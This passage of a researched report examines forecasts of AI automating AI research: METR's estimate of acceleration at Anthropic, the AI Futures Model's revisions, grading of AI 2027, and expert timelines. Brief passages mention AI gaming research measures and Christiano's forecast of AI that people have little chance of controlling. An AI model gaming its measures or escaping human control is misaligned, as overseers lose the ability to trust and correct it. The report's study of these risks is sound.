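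There is less evidence that these ties distorted the result. METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May, and in November it criticised the wording of the company's August report and drew attention to the redactions. This suggests that METR was not trying to please Anthropic. But honest evaluators can still share the assumptions of people they know, and both organisations employ many people who have long expected AI to speed up its own development. An evaluator without those connections might interpret ambiguous evidence differently.

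### Discoveries in public view

Public discoveries can be studied without a company's permission. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, August 2026) uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. It appeared in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates. Using public records avoids redactions, and studying discoveries avoids the narrowness of benchmarks because discoveries are results that people wanted for their own sake.

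Counting discoveries has its own problems. More reported software flaws could mean that models have improved, or that many more people are running the same models. A count also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one unless somebody grades them. In another note, from April, METR examines who deserves credit on a smaller scale, sorting contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, into those made by people and those made by AI agents.

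Of the three fields Cunningham and Rush examine, algorithms are the most directly involved in the feedback loop, since a better algorithm can make the next AI system cheaper to train. Public records are also most likely to mislead in this field, because AI companies keep their best training methods secret. The public rate of discovery could stay flat while the private rate doubled.

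## Forecasting models and their record

Forecasters could rarely check their predictions about the AI research feedback loop itself until METR estimated the pace inside Anthropic. The AI Futures Project has an unusually detailed record. Since April 2025 it has published dated forecasts, the models behind them and reviews of its own errors.

### From effective compute to superhuman research

The AI Futures Model simulates one leading AI company. It combines people, AI labour and experiment compute into research effort, which raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and at choosing experiments, which raises research effort again. The same equations apply throughout, but the AI Futures Project divides the path into three stages because different things drive progress in each.

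Until AC arrives, the main question is how much effective compute an AI needs to replace a company's programmers. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters estimated this by extending METR's trend in time horizons and guessing the horizon AC would require. The model then calculates when the company will have enough effective compute to reach that horizon. Slower growth in chips or staff delays AC, and help from AI speeds it up.

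The shape of the trend matters even more. The forecasters prefer a curve that gets steeper over time. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the forecasters, switched to an exponential curve and kept his other settings, his date for AC moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, the exponential curve gave 2030.

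Between AC and SAR, research taste becomes the main driver of progress. Faster coding lets a company start its planned experiments sooner, but it still has to wait for chips to run them on. Better taste lets it learn more from each experiment. The time from AC to SAR depends on how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much automated coding speeds up research in the meantime.

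After SAR, the forecasters ask whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating. With the December model's median settings, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

This has the same form as the earlier formula for full automation, 2^(1/r − 1), with an r of about 0.8. Taste alone would therefore not sustain an acceleration. The model behind *AI 2027* had used values of r between 1.56 and 2.77, which make each doubling take 64% to 78% as long as the last. In the December model, doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. More chips and better coding also speed up progress, so a fast takeoff is possible in some of the other simulations. The time from SAR to superintelligence ranges from months to the time needed to build enough additional chips. TED-AI arrives between the two.

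### Which inputs come from data

| Part of the model | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Past growth in chips, staff and capability scores | When that growth will slow |
| Automation of coding | Time horizons, surveys of programmers, company revenue | The level that corresponds to AC, and how suddenly the last coding tasks become automatable |
| Research taste | How quickly AI has passed through the human range on other tasks | AI's taste when AC arrives, and how much more the best researchers learn per experiment than typical ones |
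| General ability | Very little | How research ability translates into TED-AI |

The judgements sometimes change a lot. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon AC would need at an 80% success rate from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The project also doubted that any finite horizon would be the right requirement.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to date AC. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters still had to guess what revenue would correspond to AC. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. A simplified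 version of the method is:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which would put AC in May 2028.

The same calculation gives September 2027 if programmers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's engineers had reported. It gives spring 2030 if they were only 1.04 times as fast, the lowest estimate from METR's 2026 trial. METR considered its estimates too low, so Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

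The estimate of the doubling time is no better supported. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier figure is the median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. The forecasters raised their estimate to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

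The full model replaces the constant doubling time with one that shrinks as AI approaches AC. It also lets AI speed up the growth of effective compute. The August version added a delay, because a company must train a new model before it can benefit fully from better software. This change lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

### How the dates moved

*AI 2027* described events unfolding somewhat faster than its authors' median forecasts. In the scenario, AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's co-authors. The table shows how the forecasts have changed since *AI 2027* was published.

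| Published | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 | First forecasts with *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | AC: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | Less help from AI before full coding automation, slower growth in chips and staff, and a limit from experiment compute |
| April 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo's lower requirement for AC |
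| August 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added to the evidence |
| November 2026 | SAR: probably in 2027, according to all the authors | METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic |

The rows do not all describe the same event. A superhuman coder had to match a company's best programmers while working 30 times as fast and in 30 times the number, so it is a harder milestone than AC. SAR normally comes after AC, so the change in November is larger than it looks from the dates. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

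The December delay came mostly from changes to the model's design. With median settings, the model's forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, and about one year each to revised parameters, slower growth in inputs and the limit imposed by experiment compute.

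The old model omitted diminishing returns. It predicted that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even as ideas became harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Both corrections were justified, but they lowered the model's estimate of AI's help at the stage where METR later estimated a large effect. They may not have improved the forecast if other inputs were also wrong.

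The forecasters had relied only partly on the old model. Its median for a superhuman coder was as late as December 2028 in one version, but Lifland had added more than a year to allow for unknown errors, making his forecast 2030. In December 2025 he also moved the new model's median later, from late 2030 to about 2032, to allow for possible errors and data shortages. The first adjustment made his forecast more accurate, but his later updates suggest that the second made it less so.

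By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 months in Lifland's. It also gave a little weight to AI researchers who had stood by their predictions of early automation.

All three updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier. Forecasters who weigh their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, but Kokotajlo wrote in December that he expected his next update to move the dates earlier, partly because of private information. He was right about the direction, which suggests he should have forecast earlier dates at the time. He had also thought a slowdown in benchmark trends within a year or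 two was more likely than not.

The ranges around these dates are wide. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. A forecast as wide as Lifland's is hard to prove wrong, and a single arrival date will be weak evidence of whether its probabilities were sensible.

Older models have erred in both directions. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. Cotra's 2020 report had a median forecast of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson's 2023 model originally gave 2040 for AI that could do nearly everything people can. When forecasters put recent growth in compute and algorithms into Davidson's model, its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

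### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* included many predictions that its authors could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measured quantity with the scenario and calculated the pace of real progress relative to it, where 1 means exactly on schedule. They estimated the overall pace at about 0.65 in February 2026 and raised the estimate to about 0.75 in July, when they had more data.

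| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | A rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | The path of the April 2025 model at the scenario's speed | 1.04 times the expected pace |
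| AI's effect on software research | A steady rise from early 2025 | Well behind schedule |

The result for time horizons depends on which prediction is used for comparison. The graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error and showed a faster rise than the model predicted. Actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed.

The overall grade depends on how one combines the results. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 0.58 to 0.66, while individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9, but it had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the large miss on SWE-bench. Part of the improvement over February may therefore come from the change in method.

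The written predictions were also mixed. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that coding agents would work more independently and that general assistants would struggle to find regular users. It put Chinese models about six months behind American ones, close to the project's later estimate of seven months. But it also predicted that China would merge its leading AI efforts by mid-2026, and the project saw no sign that this had happened. The project also judged that AI companies had not reached the security standard described in the scenario.

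These grades are better evidence about the direction of events than about their timing. At 0.65 of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Neither calculation allowed for a jump in AI's effect on research, which seems to have gone from the slowest of the graded measures to ahead of schedule by November.

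### Deriving the 1.7-fold acceleration

METR's central figures for Anthropic were an overall acceleration of 1.9 and an AI share of about 80%. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) makes clear that the 80% applies only to the additional pace, which gives:

AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Other ways to separate AI's contribution from that of other causes give similar results. If their effects multiply, AI accounts for a factor of 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. If the baseline is what Anthropic would achieve now without AI, the other causes raise that baseline to 1.18 times the old pace, and AI accounts for a factor of 1.9/1.18, or 1.61.

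The uncertainty in METR's figures matters much more. If AI's share is 80%, the acceleration attributable to AI is 1.24 to 2.6 using METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and 1.32 using its figure of 1.4 for models from all developers.

Lifland and colleagues took 1.7 as their central figure for the acceleration in November. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which reaches this level in about April 2027. In August, even the most aggressive of the three models, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November.

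The August inputs explain the surprise. If coding uplift was 2 in August and uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have been about 2.5 in November. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and chips supplied half of past progress, making all research labour 2.5 times as productive would make software progress 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require an uplift of about 6 across all research labour.

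If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the August settings were about right and the forecasters have updated too much. If it is near the middle, the forecasters badly underestimated how much AI was already helping.

### Six ways to date SAR

Lifland and colleagues then used five simple methods and a filtered version of their full model to forecast SAR.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
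|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Taste keeps improving at the recent, faster rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's recent shift towards AI-led research continues | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each additional point raises uplift by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
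| Davidson's toy model | Software progress alone can sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The full model's equations hold, and only runs that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 |

The research taste method shows how much of the change comes from the new baseline alone. It reaches SAR in 2027 if the recent pace continues for a year, even without a stronger feedback loop, so it depends less on disputed values of r. However, it assumes that faster gains on benchmarks bring equally fast gains in taste, which METR did not measure directly.

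The labour uplift method gives the latest date, even though staff probably overstate their uplift. It leaves out any further acceleration from automation, and the forecasters think uplift may grow faster than exponentially. The automation-level method also leaves out this acceleration. Claude did none of Anthropic's measured work fully autonomously in August, so for this method the forecasters have to use how quickly tasks have moved between the lower levels to infer when AI will work alone.

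The fourth method starts from the observation that AI's effect on research must recently have grown faster than its benchmark scores. It gives a date of December 2027 if the self-reported history of uplift is accurate. If the self-reports are wrong and AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, the whole effect appeared within 12 months, and the same reasoning gives July 2027, five months earlier.

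Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can sustain its own acceleration. SAR would come before superintelligence, so the model also implies a date for SAR. Because the model assumes that the acceleration is self-sustaining, it can't be used to test whether it will be.

For the filtered forecast, Lifland and colleagues used the August settings and kept only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. Few did, and in the median one of these, AI already matched a typical human researcher in taste by September. The kept simulations also include further acceleration from automation, which helps to explain the early date of February 2027. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later, because most of the runs that passed the first filter had been accelerating even faster.

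The February 2027 forecast therefore depends on an assumption that other evidence could contradict. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This does not refute the assumption, because a typical researcher may not often make such contributions either. But a direct test of research taste would be more useful than running the model again.

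Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most use Anthropic's figures from the past year, and the same forecasters chose how to apply them. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would move later. Overall, the forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. For TED-AI to arrive by then, AI would also have to become better than experts in fields far from AI research within months.

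### How the forecasters explain their error

Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation in both the model's parameters and its structure. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns how the model treats coding by AI that is close to the AC milestone.

The model depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across coding tasks. If a few tasks remain much harder than the rest, the need for people to do them limits the speed of research for a long time after AI has learned to do most of the coding. If the last tasks are only slightly harder than the others, uplift rises steeply as AI approaches AC. A small error in the assumed difficulty of the last tasks can therefore cause a large error in the predicted speed of research.

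The filtered simulations suggest that research taste may also have been better than the forecasters thought. In August Lifland had already raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, after seeing results from P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo's estimate was 3, and his model still gave the November acceleration a very low probability, so faster improvement in taste alone is unlikely to explain the forecasting error.

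These explanations imply different forecasts. If coding agents caused most of the surprise, the gain could level off once coding takes almost no effort and experiments limit research. If AI's taste is already close to that of a typical researcher, AI can also make better use of experiments, and SAR is nearer. Either case can produce the 1.7 figure, so fitting the model to it cannot show which is correct.

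### What a six-week delay does

Forecasters can also use the model to estimate the effect of a decision. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

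The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic can use any better methods it finds when training begins, so the delayed model should be better than the one it would otherwise have trained. The company loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. Losing that help would delay progress by about two and a half days if it would have made research 6% faster, and by about ten days if it would have made research 30% faster. The result is therefore sensitive to how much new AI systems contribute to research, which the August model seems to have underestimated.

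A waiting period slows the loop more directly. Under this policy, a company waits a set time after finishing a new model before using it to develop more capable AI. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates applying it throughout the takeoff would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by four. Amodei has suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland expects to delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. These longer estimates assume the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

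The waiting period has a larger effect than postponing a single training run because it applies to every improvement. The ranking of the two policies is more reliable than the exact number of days because it depends on whether researchers keep getting new models on time. The ranking also means that Anthropic should lose little of its lead from its six-week delay. The company can improve its security during the delay if it uses the time well, but the rest of the world gains almost no extra time to prepare.

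## Why forecasters disagree about how near the threshold is

The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every office job. Part of this gap would remain even if the forecasters agreed about the technology, because they are predicting the dates of different events under different conditions.

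### The event each forecast dates

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In November he changed his forecast to 2030 at the latest. Christiano gave an even more urgent forecast three days later in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano has recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind, also expect general AI within a few years (*'It's Soon'*, Free Press Journal, 2026; *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, 2026). The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast date three years closer (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait and explained why to Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

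The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the views of a standing panel. Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate in large forecasting competitions.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything, with people having little chance of controlling it | About one in three within a year, if development does not slow |
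| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
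| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Panel: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel: experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. A system that was too expensive, or that a company kept for its own research, would not count, so Christiano's superintelligence could exist before the panel's AGI even though it is far more capable.

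Panel members also forecast when they would agree that the technology had arrived, which might be later than its actual arrival. Forecasts of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of an earlier survey after critics found that it had framed such a question incorrectly.

The forecasts also make different assumptions. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts put the 75% point at 2065. A straight line between the two dates suggests that, without the assumption, they reach even odds in about 2057. Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so their dates are earlier than they would be if they allowed for new laws or pauses. Christiano also gave a one-in-three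 chance within a year rather than a median date, which is compatible with a median of 2028 or one well into the 2030s.

The panel's survey closed on 11 May, months before METR's report on Anthropic. If the experts had since moved their date by as much as Sentinel did, their median would still be 2047. Erdil is a better comparison because he spoke in late November, when all this evidence was public. His median was still ten years later than the date by which Patel expects superintelligence. "Full automation" may be a harder milestone, but Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about the same event, a software-driven explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

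Different definitions and survey dates therefore explain much of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050, but they don't explain the disagreement about the feedback loop. The two men agreed that even the lower probability is high enough that governments need a plan.

### Two studies of the acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would mean progress three times as fast.

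The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate, and neither expected growth in computing power to speed up much.

METR then asked how various discoveries would change these forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%, and experts would raise theirs only to 20.5%. Taken at face value, these answers mean that the discovery would barely change the experts' forecast, perhaps because many of them already expected it. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

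The groups disagreed more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention, an argument similar to the case for slow adoption.

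The pilot is too small to show what experts generally believe, and METR calls the results only suggestive. But the pilot's question has become more relevant, because its baseline ends before the industry's speed-up in April 2024. If that speed-up (1.9-fold) and the later one at Anthropic (also 1.9-fold) multiply, Anthropic's progress is now about 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024. Replacing the Anthropic figure with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 2.7. Neither product measures effective compute directly, and to meet the condition in the pilot's question, the pace would have to average three times the baseline for two years.

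Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The questions covered whether AI would automate AI research, what could hinder this and what governments should do.

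Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But most company researchers saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

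The sample may exaggerate how widely researchers share these concerns. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten came through professional contacts and recommendations, including contacts made in an AI safety programme. The first author alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

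Field and colleagues also asked participants what evidence would change their minds. Better coding came up in eight transcripts, and demonstrations such as success in mathematics competitions, the discovery of a new algorithm or the autonomous training of a model came up in five. One participant suggested a time horizon of 40 hours, and another a tenfold uplift for researchers. Within about a year of the interviews, AI was writing most of the code at leading companies, and Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold speed-up. Sceptics can accept these results and still doubt that AI has good research ideas, so tests of judgement would now be more informative than further coding results.

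### From proving theorems to improving AI

Patel thinks that recent progress in mathematics shows AI can transform AI research before it has good ideas of its own. His argument has five steps:

1. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
2. It made this progress without showing that it could ask deep questions or open new fields.
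3. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so proving a long list of conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody knows why the methods work.
4. Many of these methods come from persistence and from combining known ideas. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, researchers had already studied attention, its central mechanism. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.
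5. Better methods carry over to other fields. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. AI that is good only at AI research could therefore produce AI that is better at nearly everything.

Patel expects this process to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year.

The second step refers to an August essay, *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (Ord, 2026), in which Ord argues that proving a statement is only part of a mathematician's work, because somebody must first find a statement worth proving. There are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could settle each one in a microsecond would never reach the important ones by going through them all.

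Ord also argues that a good question already contains most of the information in its answer. A theorem, for example, is a yes-or-no question plus one bit, the answer "yes". Finding the question can therefore be at least half the work. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can find good questions. There is no good benchmark for this skill, and so no good reward for training it, though Ord accepts that AI may learn it quickly.

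Patel's third step answers part of this objection. A company does not need an AI that recognises profound questions if it can ask which change to a model lowers its error on unseen text. But the company still has to choose which changes to test, and a poor choice can waste a large training run, whereas a failed proof attempt usually wastes little. Patel's transformer example supports both sides, because it shows that a valuable combination of known ideas was available and that skilled researchers may have missed it for two years.

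*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses another objection, raised by a reader, that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot game. Patel replies that researchers already have good general measures, such as error on unseen text and the number of open mathematical problems solved, and that they could also test how quickly an AI masters a new video game.

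The same reader thought he had assumed that AI would handle the data. Patel and a Princeton student had compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than architecture did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers might do it too. But the study used public datasets and covered only pretraining, so it does not show that AI could replace the specialists who supply examples and grade answers later in training.

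In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts much of Patel's evidence but draws a different conclusion. He expects AI to surpass people at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which would make experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect this to make models dramatically different in nature. He thinks easier engineering makes good ideas more valuable, and that people would still supply them.

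Historical tests could help settle this. Hassabis has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. A test closer to AI research would give a model trained on nothing later than 2015 a fixed budget for experiments. If it invented something like the transformer, Ord and Lambert would have a strong reason to expect good research ideas from AI, but if it only tried small adjustments, Patel's fourth step would look much weaker. Companies could run a similar test of current work by having AI and experienced researchers each choose a set of experiments, then comparing how many of the results hold in a large training run.

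### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Forecasters also differ in how far they trust evidence from inside the companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd doubted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview, partly because METR's 2025 trial had given reason to distrust such self-reports. He preferred a 1.6-fold estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. A gain of that size would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

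Todd also proposed a public test. If Mythos was a real jump, he expected it to have a time horizon of about six hours at an 80% success rate, which would be six months of normal progress in two months. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half that. But by November METR, using private data, thought Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

Mowshowitz argues that people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, but not by much. It is still reasonable to trust a company's claim more after outsiders have examined the data. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with very different forecasts, and a reader who discounts the redacted evidence has little reason to choose the middle of that range.

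Future models' scores will provide a check on the private evidence. If the recent pace on Anthropic's capability index continues, the company's best model in October 2027 should score about 29 points higher than its best model a year earlier. A gain close to 15 points, the old yearly rate, should make people who relied on the private evidence more doubtful, while a gain of 29 or more should persuade many of those who had dismissed it. To show that AI caused the gain, Anthropic would also have to disclose how fast its training compute and staff had grown.

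This check works only if companies keep releasing their best models or publishing their scores. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to use AI that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected them to release it. The most common reason given for keeping it internal was that releasing it would help competitors. If companies do withhold these models, outsiders could have the least evidence when progress is fastest.

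### Whether insiders know better

Company researchers see unreleased models and watch old objections fail, which may justify their confidence. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics have biases too. One told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, and another said that a researcher who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot.

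People who have worked at leading companies disagree with each other. Hassabis, Legg and Erdil all work at Google DeepMind, but their forecast dates span more than ten years. The former company researchers who were interviewed also had mixed views about how clear the path is, though there were only four of them.

Company leaders' recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts expected somewhat slower progress. Todd made the comparison after the fact, and leaders' public remarks are harder to score than survey answers.

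A better comparison would be to give outside researchers temporary access to a company's private data. If their forecasts then moved close to the staff's, outsiders would have a reason to trust insiders more. If they kept their later dates, selection and incentives would better explain the staff's confidence.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The largest recent errors have mostly been underestimates. The table's results for 2022 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and its coding forecast comes from the same institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The results for the survey of 421 people come from a review by Epoch AI.

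| Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament participants, 2022 | Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | An unsolved problem of Millennium Prize kind: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
| 421 people interested in AI, for the end of 2025 | FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test: 40% | 40.7% |
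| Same survey | SWE-bench Verified: 88% | 80.9% |
| Same survey | Cybench, a test of hacking skills: 62% | 82% |
| Same survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Time horizon at 80% success: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May |

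Some of these results are less dramatic than they look. According to a reader of the institute's article, the coding score of 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems, 3 of which earlier models had collectively solved already. The survey of 421 people attracted participants who expected fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted benchmark results much better than the other groups did, but still underestimated revenue by almost half.

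Participants in the 2022 tournament expected carbon capture and green hydrogen to advance much faster than they did, so forecasters do not underestimate every technology. Their errors about AI were also large. On four AI measures, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%.

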